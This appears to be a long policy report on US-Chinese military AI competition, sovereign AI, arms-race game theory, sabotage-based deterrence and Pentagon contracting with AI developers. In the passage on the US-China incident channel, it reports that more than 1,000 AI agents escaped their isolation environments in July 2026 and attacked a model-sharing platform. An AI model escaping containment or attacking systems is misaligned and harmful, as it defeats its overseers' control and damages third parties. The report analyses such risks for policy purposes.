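Probasco and colleagues read a large share of more than 9,000 PLA purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA issues these requests before it chooses a supplier, and Probasco and colleagues stress that they cannot establish whether it received a workable system or adopted it. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments that the PLA expected might fail.

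Public notices are also an unrepresentative sample. The PLA does not publish its secret purchases, and Probasco and colleagues think it advertises sensitive projects partly to reach firms outside the traditional defence industry. If so, the public record will exaggerate the importance of those firms. The work is also hard to check, because the requests have since disappeared from the internet and CSET does not cite them individually.

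Claims about performance are weaker still. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and speed is not a measure of the assessments' quality. Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Readers can easily make that mistake with a list of things the PLA would like to buy.

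The records are good evidence of what the PLA wants. Several research groups have found the same interest in DeepSeek, surveillance and systems that help commanders make decisions. How much of this technology Chinese forces now use remains unknown.

### Does the state direct its developers?

Many American officials see Chinese developers as instruments of the state. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the release of open-weight models a Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. The committees also reported that people connected with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026.

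The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed. Similar visits happen in the United States, where Anthropic engineers reportedly worked inside the NSA. Chinese firms also have commercial reasons to publish weights. A little-known developer can win users quickly by giving its model away, then charge them for hosting and support.

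Events in late 2026 make it harder to argue that China has a fixed open-weight strategy. In October, its commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could be used to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and "world-leading" language models might face restrictions too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba then released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities.

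Those companies acted before the proposal became law, so the government clearly has great influence over them. But it was restricting the release of models they had already built, which is different from telling them what to build. Commercial motives could also explain their actions, since Alibaba can charge for a model that nobody can download. Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models would soon be capable of real harm, and American developers had already limited access to their own best cyber models.

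China also offers subsidies and tax incentives to firms that adapt civilian products for military use, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's report on CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul. The article describes the PLA as "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and betting on many small improvements. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial developers, not the government, are building China's most capable models.

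Chinese leaders want to reach the frontier. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Yet they have been willing to put independence from foreign chips ahead of speed. Beijing has issued guidance to limit developers' use of those chips, even though Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training.

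The evidence best fits a state that sets limits, funds the uses it favors and can demand help, while companies decide most of what they train. This evidence comes from public sources, which would not show a secret state project to train a frontier model.

### Sovereign AI

States without a leading developer have less to gain from a race for the best model because they can't win it. But they can still lose access to models developed elsewhere, as allied governments did in June 2026 with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

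Sovereign AI is AI that a state can keep running without depending on a foreign government or company. Sovereignty is a matter of degree, because an AI system needs model weights, chips, a data centre, electricity and people to maintain it, and a state might control some of these and import the rest.

How quickly a cut-off disrupts a government's work depends on what the supplier cuts off. A ministry that uses a model hosted abroad loses it as soon as the supplier blocks its account. If the ministry instead runs an open-weight model on imported chips in its own building, the model keeps working after the chip maker stops selling to it. Problems arise only when chips fail or the ministry wants to run a larger model.

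Downloading an open-weight model is a cheap way for a state to gain some independence, but the copy it downloads won't improve on its own. A state that counts on downloading a better model every year depends on developers continuing to publish them, and Alibaba's change of policy suggests that they may stop.

Companies also use "sovereign" loosely in their advertising. An American firm may run a "sovereign cloud" in Europe with European staff, but under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a US company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A system that the customer runs itself, with no connection to the supplier, is safer, although it still needs the supplier's updates and spare parts.

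### Britain

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 made greater use of AI and autonomy an immediate priority. It recommended a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons, so that a ship or an aircraft could strike a target found by a drone. The government promised more than £1 billion for it. Such a network depends more on reliable software and connections than on a British frontier model.

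Britain has mostly turned to American companies. It signed a non-binding memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 on using AI in public services, and another with OpenAI in July that listed defence and security among the possible uses. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir, and Google Cloud announced a £400 million contract to provide the ministry with a secure cloud.

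The government has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British companies. That could help a promising start-up, but it is much smaller than Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

Britain's advantage is that AISI tests some American models before release, so British officials know unusually well what the best ones can do. But testing a model gives Britain no right to keep using it, and a non-binding memorandum would be little help if Washington ordered a developer to stop serving foreigners.

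### France

France has gone further towards independence because it has its own developer. In 2024 the armed forces ministry created AMIAD, an agency for defence AI, to build expertise inside the state. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives all the armed forces and several public research bodies access to the company's models and services. The models run on French infrastructure.

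Mistral's models have generally scored below the best American ones, so France is accepting some loss of quality in exchange for control. The loss may hardly matter for summarising reports or searching documents, but it could matter a good deal in cyber operations.

Foreign companies still supply much of the computing hardware behind French military AI. Mistral trains its models on chips from the American company Nvidia. The French defence ministry chose Orange, a French company, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American one, for its classified AI supercomputer. The US government could not switch off a Mistral model already running on French military computers, but it could make the next supercomputer much harder to buy.

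### NATO and the European Union

NATO wants AI that its members can use together. The allies asked for faster adoption and shared ways of testing in their revised AI strategy of July 2024. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters, about six months after setting out what it needed. Later that year it chose Google to provide a separate cloud for one of its training and analysis centres.

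NATO thus relies on American companies for software at the centre of its command system. This is less strange than it would be for a single state, because the United States is NATO's most powerful member and the allies already depend on American satellites and aircraft. But if the other members quarrelled with Washington, they might lose the software and much of their military support at the same time.

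The European Union is a much smaller military buyer. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and its AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission mainly contributes by funding industry. In February 2025 it proposed a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, to help European developers train very large models. The fund's purpose is mainly economic, and most of the chips would probably come from Nvidia.

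### South Korea and Israel

South Korea wants national foundation models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, an unusually exact target. Its science ministry chose five teams to develop them in August 2025 and dropped two in January 2026, including one led by the internet company Naver. Officials objected that Naver's model was not Korean enough because it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, even though that component was free and openly available.

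The programme is civilian, but a model that the state could run for itself would also suit the armed forces. Like France, South Korea still depends on foreign hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.

Israel has more experience of using AI in war than almost any other state, and its defence ministry set up a directorate for AI and autonomy in January 2025. Its forces build many of their own targeting and intelligence systems but have run some of their work on American cloud services. In September 2025 Microsoft decided on its own to cut off certain services to a unit of the defence ministry, despite Israel's close alliance with the United States. It did so after the Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

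### Three choices compared

Governments seldom state these preferences outright, so the table infers them partly from what each government has bought.

| Buyer | Frontier or sufficient model? | Buy or build? | Whom does it fear depending on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier | Buys from American developers | A single developer that limits or withdraws its model |
| China | Sufficient for most present uses; frontier as a national goal | Adapts open Chinese models, mostly through contractors | American chip makers and the US government |
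| Britain | Access to the frontier | Mostly buys American | The US government, though it largely accepts the risk |
| France | Sufficient | Buys from a French developer | American companies and the US government |
| NATO | Sufficient | Buys American | No clear public position |
| South Korea | Close to the frontier | Pays Korean companies to build | Foreign developers, whether American or Chinese |
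| Israel | Sufficient for most uses | Builds its own systems, partly on American clouds | American cloud companies |

Whether a state chooses a frontier model or one that is good enough depends heavily on which models it can get. France might well want the best model if a French company made it, and the PLA's interest in DeepSeek may be partly because it cannot openly buy from Anthropic or OpenAI.

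Fear of dependence does not predict what a state buys. Britain and France face much the same risk in depending on the United States but have responded differently, largely because France has its own model developer, Mistral. Nearly all states still need American chips. China has tried hardest to replace them, which may slow its developers' progress.

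## Whether competition between states is an AI arms race

Only the United States and China have developers near the frontier, so a race between states for the best model is mainly between those two. Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Stephen Jackson, the UN's resident coordinator in China, described them as two countries in front with everyone else running to catch up.

Whether competition between states over AI is an arms race depends on the definition. There is little public evidence of an arms race in the strict sense that scholars of war use. There is better evidence of a security dilemma, especially in cyber operations, and much of the rest of the competition is ordinary rivalry over technology.

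### Three names for a rivalry

In an arms race, two or more states build up their military power unusually fast, each because the other is doing so. Two countries expanding their forces are not racing if each is worried about a different enemy. Competition in AI would be an arms race only if military spending on AI were growing unusually fast in the competing countries and officials were reacting to each other's programmes.

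In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to be safer, those steps make another state less safe, and the second state responds, all without hostile intent on either side. The term applies only if both states mainly want safety and neither can be sure that the other does. If one is planning an attack, the other's fear is correct and the situation is not a security dilemma.

In a technology competition, states and companies try to invent, sell and use better products. The term fits if most of the benefit comes from using the technology and a rival's progress does little harm. Second place can still be valuable, because a country can grow rich by using machines that foreigners invented.

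Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology at the Center for a New American Security, rejected the arms-race label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so a military that adopts it is not stockpiling a weapon.

Publicly reported spending has grown since then but still partly supports his view. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for autonomy, mostly for drones and other vehicles, was between 1% and 2% of its total budget request, and the Chinese military contracts that CSET collected were also small. Secret budgets, such as the one for the spy agencies' computers, could change this conclusion.

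Scharre warned that fear of falling behind could lead militaries to field AI before testing it properly, which would make every country less safe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close to endorsing speed over proper testing in his January 2026 memorandum.

The US and Chinese governments react to each other more visibly in trade policy than in weapons. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Each government was trying to limit what the other could obtain, which is different from building more weapons in response.

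### Jervis on the security dilemma

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worse at some times than at others, depending on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
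|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | The most dangerous case: each state's precautions threaten the other, and striking first pays | States still alarm each other, but each can become safer without making the other much less safe |
| **They look different** | A state can show that it is peaceful, but an aggressor still has good prospects | The safest case |

Cyber models belong in the top row. The NSA has tested Anthropic's Mythos for both defence and attack. A Chinese official who learned only that the NSA had the model could not tell which it was for. The NSA could not easily prove that it wanted the model only for defence, even if that were true.

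It is less clear whether attackers have the advantage. Defenders can run the same model on their own software first and fix the flaws it finds, but system owners are often slow to install fixes. Governments can reduce the danger without threatening anyone by getting their hospitals, power companies and ministries to install fixes faster.

Other uses are less alarming. If China used a model to plan its army's fuel deliveries, American forces would face a somewhat better-supplied opponent but would have little reason to fear a sudden attack.

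### A calculation with two states

In this invented example, two states each have a capability of 10. They divide a prize worth 100 in proportion to their capabilities, so each gets 50. Either can raise its capability to 12 at a cost of 3.

A state that upgrades alone has 12 of the 22 units of capability, so its share rises from 50 to about 54.5 and its rival's falls to about 45.5. Subtracting 3 for the upgrade leaves the first state with about 51.5, which is still more than it started with. If the rival then upgrades too, the shares return to 50 each, and subtracting 3 from each leaves both states with 47.

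Each state does better by upgrading, whether or not its rival does. It gets 51.5 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 47 instead of 45.5 if the rival upgrades. So both upgrade, and both end up worse off than when they started. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither state is aggressive or mistaken.

The race may not end there. If every further 2 units also cost 3, both states will go on to 14 and then 16. They stop at 16 because the next step would raise a state's share by only 2.9, less than the step would cost. By then each has spent 9 and has 41 left.

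The result changes if upgrading is dangerous enough. Suppose each upgrade adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the whole prize. A state that upgrades while its rival doesn't can now expect about 48.8, so it prefers to keep its 50. It also prefers to hold back if the rival upgrades. But if each upgrade adds only 2 points, both states still upgrade, and they end with 45 each and a 4% chance of disaster. Below about 2.8 points per upgrade, the risk makes the outcome worse but doesn't stop the race.

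A third version assumes that the danger comes from the technology existing at all. If either state upgrades, there is a 10% chance of disaster, and a second upgrade doesn't increase it. Each state now wants to hold back if its rival holds back, but to upgrade if its rival upgrades, because the danger is then there anyway. The situation is stable if both hold back or if both upgrade, so a lot depends on what each state believes about the other.

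Capability can also benefit both states, for example through new medicines that both can use. Suppose each upgrade adds 10 to the prize. A state that upgrades alone ends with 57, while its rival still has 50. If both upgrade, each gets 57. Both should therefore upgrade, and neither has reason to object when the other does.

| Version | Neither upgrades | This state alone | Rival alone | Both | Outcome |
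|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | 51.5 | 45.5 | 47 | Both upgrade and lose |
| Each upgrade adds a 2-point risk | 50 | 50.5 | 44.5 | 45 | Both upgrade and lose more |
| Each upgrade adds a 5-point risk | 50 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 42 | Neither upgrades |
| 10% risk if anyone upgrades | 50 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 42 | Both or neither |
| Each upgrade adds 10 to the prize | 50 | 57 | 50 | 57 | Both upgrade and gain |

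Each number in the table is the average outcome for one state. The numbers show why people who agree about how states behave can still disagree about AI. Someone who expects AI mostly to cure diseases is thinking of the bottom row, while someone who expects it to decide wars is thinking of the top one.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied a related problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, every team is already racing and chooses how much safety to give up to win.

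Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

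The equilibrium is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. With *n* teams, it depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *s* = *c* / (1 + *e* × (*n* − 1)).
- If everybody knows everything, the leading team chooses *s* = lead / *e*, where the lead is its margin in capability over the second team.

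In all three cases, *s* cannot go above 1. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A higher *μ* makes it safer, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

When two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 know nothing about either team's capability, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster. The average risk is 33% if each knows its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows neither capability probably won't change who wins by reducing safety, but it will certainly make its own AI more dangerous. A leader that knows both capabilities knows exactly how much safety it can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose full safety and still win.

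Knowing more about a rival sometimes lowers the risk. If *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability but 42% when each also knows the other's, because a team that is well ahead can see that it has room to be careful.

The model has a single winner and a disaster that harms everyone. If second place is worth having, or if an accident mainly harms the country that caused it, states have less reason to cut corners on safety than the model implies. Still, the model gives reason to doubt two common assumptions: that a state is always safer when it knows exactly how far ahead its rival is, and that a close race is healthy.

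### The argument for racing

The case for a state to push ahead as fast as it can has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable model gives its owner a decisive advantage.
2. The state that gets there first keeps the lead.
3. The rival will not stop.
4. Neither state can verify that the other is holding back.

If all four are true, a state that slows down gives its rival a lasting victory in return for a promise it can't check.

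Trump stated the first premise on 20 November 2026: "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for super intelligence, his preferred name for AI. He described the United States as leading and China as second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He had written almost the same sentence in September while dismissing calls for new safeguards, according to LBC's *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI*.

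### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best historical case against that first premise. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy. That takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers, and the country that makes the breakthrough may not be the one that spreads the technology best.

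In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the science-based chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the widespread use of machine tools and interchangeable parts in American manufacturing, and the training of many mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers across more of its economy. On this view, a country with the second-best model could gain the advantage if its hospitals, factories and army used the model well.

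One reply is that AI, unlike the steam engine, could help design better versions of itself. If AI takes over much of AI research, an early lead could grow instead of shrinking. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told a forum in Hong Kong that this kind of self-improvement has already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

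Ding's cases also concern economic power over decades, so they provide little evidence about a cyberattack that succeeds because one state found a flaw a week before the other.

A state with a short lead, however, has to use it before its rival catches up, and slow security approvals can take up much of that time. An intelligence success, such as breaking into a foreign ministry, does not by itself win a war, and nobody has yet shown that a better model can produce a decisive advantage. The premise that a short lead could be decisive is plausible if AI research speeds up sharply, but weak if progress continues near its present pace.

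### The gap between American and Chinese models

If being first brought a lasting lead, American developers should have left their Chinese rivals far behind. Two research groups have measured the gap.

Stanford University's *AI Index* uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The 2026 edition put the lead at 2.7% in March 2026. The top models then scored about 1,500, so the lead was roughly 40 points, which on Arena's scale means people would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

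Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match a score that an American model has already reached. It reported in January 2026 that every model at the top of the index since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by 7 months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

These findings are compatible because Arena's users mostly ask questions that several models can answer well, so the best model's advantage rarely shows. A seven-month gap can matter much more on hard tasks. At the rate of progress that AISI estimated in February 2026, models can complete cyber tasks about 2.8 times as long after seven months.

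Neither group can test models that developers keep private. American developers have restricted access to some of their best cyber models, so the true gap may be wider than the published one. If China has strong secret models, the gap would be narrower.

The gap between the United States and China is much larger in computing power than in model capability. Hoje Macau cites Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026 went into the United States and 10% into China. China has still kept within months of the frontier. Chinese developers can rent chips in other countries, learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of American models. As followers, they can also avoid many of the leader's failed experiments.

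So far, the leader has been months ahead, and no developer has made that lead permanent. Supporters of racing can reply that chip controls will make China's shortage of computing power matter more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Global Times reported that Trump acknowledged China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to supply them.

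A narrow gap is also a problem for anyone who wants both speed and safety, because it makes the leader more anxious to keep going. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a known, narrow lead causes the leader to give up precautions.

### Whether the rival would stop

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, has become the administration's main spokesman for the view that pausing AI development is too risky for America. He reportedly said that "the risk of not being first is high". In October 2026 Trump made him chairman of the Super Intelligence Force, a new group that coordinates federal work on AI.

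His other statements are consistent with it. In a CNBC interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause and argued that backing away while other countries developed the technology would be a poor strategy (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). He later named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors with significant technical abilities and said, "We need to stay ahead of them" (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). Of the four, only China has developers near the frontier, so the list is better evidence of how widely he sees the threat than of how many states are racing.

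Chinese evidence also supports his view. DonanımHaber reported that Chinese experts at the Hong Kong forum rejected American executives' calls to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters most. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

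The Chinese experts rejected a slowdown urged by American companies that are ahead of Chinese ones, so their position does not show whether Beijing would refuse a verified limit on both countries. They also favoured cooperating with the United States on safety. In the basic two-state example, each state upgrades even though it would prefer that neither did, so a government that keeps building may still be willing to negotiate.

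But neither government has offered the other a mutual limit on capability. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of super intelligence (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). For now the premise looks correct as a prediction, but it is weaker as a claim about what limits either government would accept if the other did too.

Clayton also mentions only the risk of being second. That risk may well be real, but it may also be dangerous to be first with a system that nobody can control. In the two-state example, a state that counts only the value of its lead will upgrade even when a 5-point risk of disaster makes upgrading a mistake.

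### Checking restraint

States can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they can't use satellites to tell what a data centre is computing. The same chips can be used to train a new frontier model or to answer questions from millions of customers. Even inside the United States, outsiders struggle to check what developers claim. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told NPR, "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying" (*Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, 2026).

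Yet a limit on AI might be partly verifiable. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and both are hard to hide. Two governments could count chips or inspect the largest data centres. Clark pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union held arms control talks during the Cold War. He supports chip controls against China but does not think competition rules out talks.

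Software would be harder to inspect. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the chips, a state could train twice as many such models under the same limit on chips. Inspections could also expose the trade secrets and weaknesses that each side is trying to hide.

How much verification helps depends on which version of the two-state example is closest to the truth. If there is a 10% risk once anyone upgrades, a state that can see its rival holding back will hold back too. In the basic version, it still gains 1.5 by upgrading first, so it must also expect the rival to respond. If the two states face the same choice every year, cheating brings 1.5 once, but if the rival finds out and upgrades every year afterwards, the cheat loses 3 in each of those years. Even a slow inspection system could therefore make cheating unattractive, as long as both states expect the competition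 to last. It would not deter a state that thinks one more upgrade will win everything, because that state expects no later losses.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state close to building an AI that would let it dominate its rivals should expect those rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They proposed this deterrent as a way to discourage a sprint for dominance without relying on trust, and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

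According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a rival would begin by spying and then covertly damage training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them. The paper argues that powerful states are already in this situation. To make it more stable, it recommends that states make clear how they would escalate and build large data centres away from cities. It also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making American chip supplies more secure.

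In the two-state example, upgrading alone raises a state's share by 4.5 and costs 3. The upgrade would no longer be worthwhile if the rival had more than about a one-in-three chance of undoing it.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that states may be unable to tell how close a rival's AI project is to success, and therefore when to act against it. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but AI development may offer no equally clear signal, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. One reply is that deterrence does not require certainty, because a government may hold back if it thinks a rival might notice. Deterrence of this kind works better against a project that needs an enormous data centre than against a small team with a clever idea.

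Sabotage might also only cause delay, because a developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and restart the training somewhere else. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, against a country that had not attacked it and might have nuclear weapons.

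This last objection is the most serious. The threat of covert sabotage is credible because states already do it, but the effects may be temporary. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would do more lasting damage, but that threat is much less credible. The proposal also recreates Jervis's most dangerous case, since a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work, and rivals who suspect this have a reason to strike early.

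### The dialogue of September 2026

The two governments have chosen a much milder way to manage the danger. American and Chinese teams, led by Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

On 25 September, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of super intelligence (SI) and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both a day later but wrote "AI" where the Americans had written "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

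玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which set out what the next meeting might cover. The two sides would try to agree on what counts as a serious risk. They would also decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and discuss how to involve other countries.

The incident channel addresses the danger that a state will mistake an attack by escaped AI agents for one ordered by a rival government. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to isolate them, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No government had ordered the attack. If agents like these had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have thought the United States was responsible. With a channel, Washington could at least explain quickly what had happened. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe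 it, since a government that had ordered the attack could offer the same explanation.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new restrictions on remote access to chips followed six days later. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the restrictions.

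Talking about safety while restricting chips can be consistent, because two states can compete over how to divide the prize and still cooperate to avoid destroying it. But joint safety work can leave both worse off if it encourages them to upgrade. In the two-state example, neither state upgrades when each upgrade adds a 5-point risk, but both do when safety work brings the risk down to 2 points, and they end up with 45 instead of 50. This matters less when both would have upgraded anyway, as the United States and China apparently would, because the lower risk then helps them both.

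Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, as 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported.

After the summit Bessent claimed a more specific result, telling CNBC that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear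 weapons. The new understanding would cover much more, if both sides describe it the same way.

Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not agreed which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. A commander who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets ranked by a model might satisfy the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

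## How governments contract with AI developers

Outsiders know about China's military AI contracts mainly from short purchasing notices, but much more is public about American ones. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which it reported on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

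### From a contract to a classified network

An agency that wants a frontier model can sign an agreement with the developer, order the model through a cloud company, or get it as part of an integrator's software. The choice affects how long the rest of the process takes, because the computers and software that run the model need security approval.

For unclassified work, the usual approval is FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use it. The process is often slow, so OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited, FedScoop reported. Anthropic's own Claude for Government became generally available only on 30 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. The service is approved at FedRAMP High, which covers sensitive unclassified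 work.

The Pentagon then applies its own Impact Levels. Some Claude models on Amazon's government cloud are approved for Levels 4 and 5, even though the Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems. Approval means that an office may run the model, but nobody has necessarily agreed to buy it.

Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Because these networks need their own copy of a model, companies that already run classified data centres have an advantage. Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level months before OpenAI won its own Pentagon award, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for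 AI tools*.

Going through an integrator can also be quick. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Claude reached classified users largely through Palantir's Maven. Palantir was offering Claude more than six months before Anthropic signed its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI and xAI signed their agreements in mid-2025, but ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, only on 31 August 2026, Vincent reported. However, the CDAO said in July 2025 that many staff could already use a frontier model through Maven and other Pentagon platforms.

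Some of this work has to be repeated for each new model. On an ordinary cloud service, the developer can switch customers to the new version with little effort from the customers. The reseller Carahsoft promised civilian agencies "continuous updates as new capabilities are released" when it sold them Claude. On a classified network, technicians have to bring in the new weights, check that the network has suitable chips, test the model and get any approval the change requires. Users then have to check whether the instructions and agents they wrote for the old model still work.

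### Why developers like other transaction agreements

The Pentagon used prototype other transaction agreements with all four developers. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) describes these agreements as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without following all the rules for traditional contracts.

Those rules, most of them in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, can require a supplier to keep its accounts in a government format, justify its prices with detailed cost data and plan its use of small businesses as subcontractors. A large arms maker spreads the expense over dozens of contracts, while an AI developer might have to reorganise its accounts for a single customer. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from the cost accounting standards and from the need for a subcontracting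 plan.

The law reserves these agreements mainly for projects in which a "nontraditional" defence contractor plays a significant part. That status depends on a company's history of defence contracts rather than its size, so even a very large developer can qualify.

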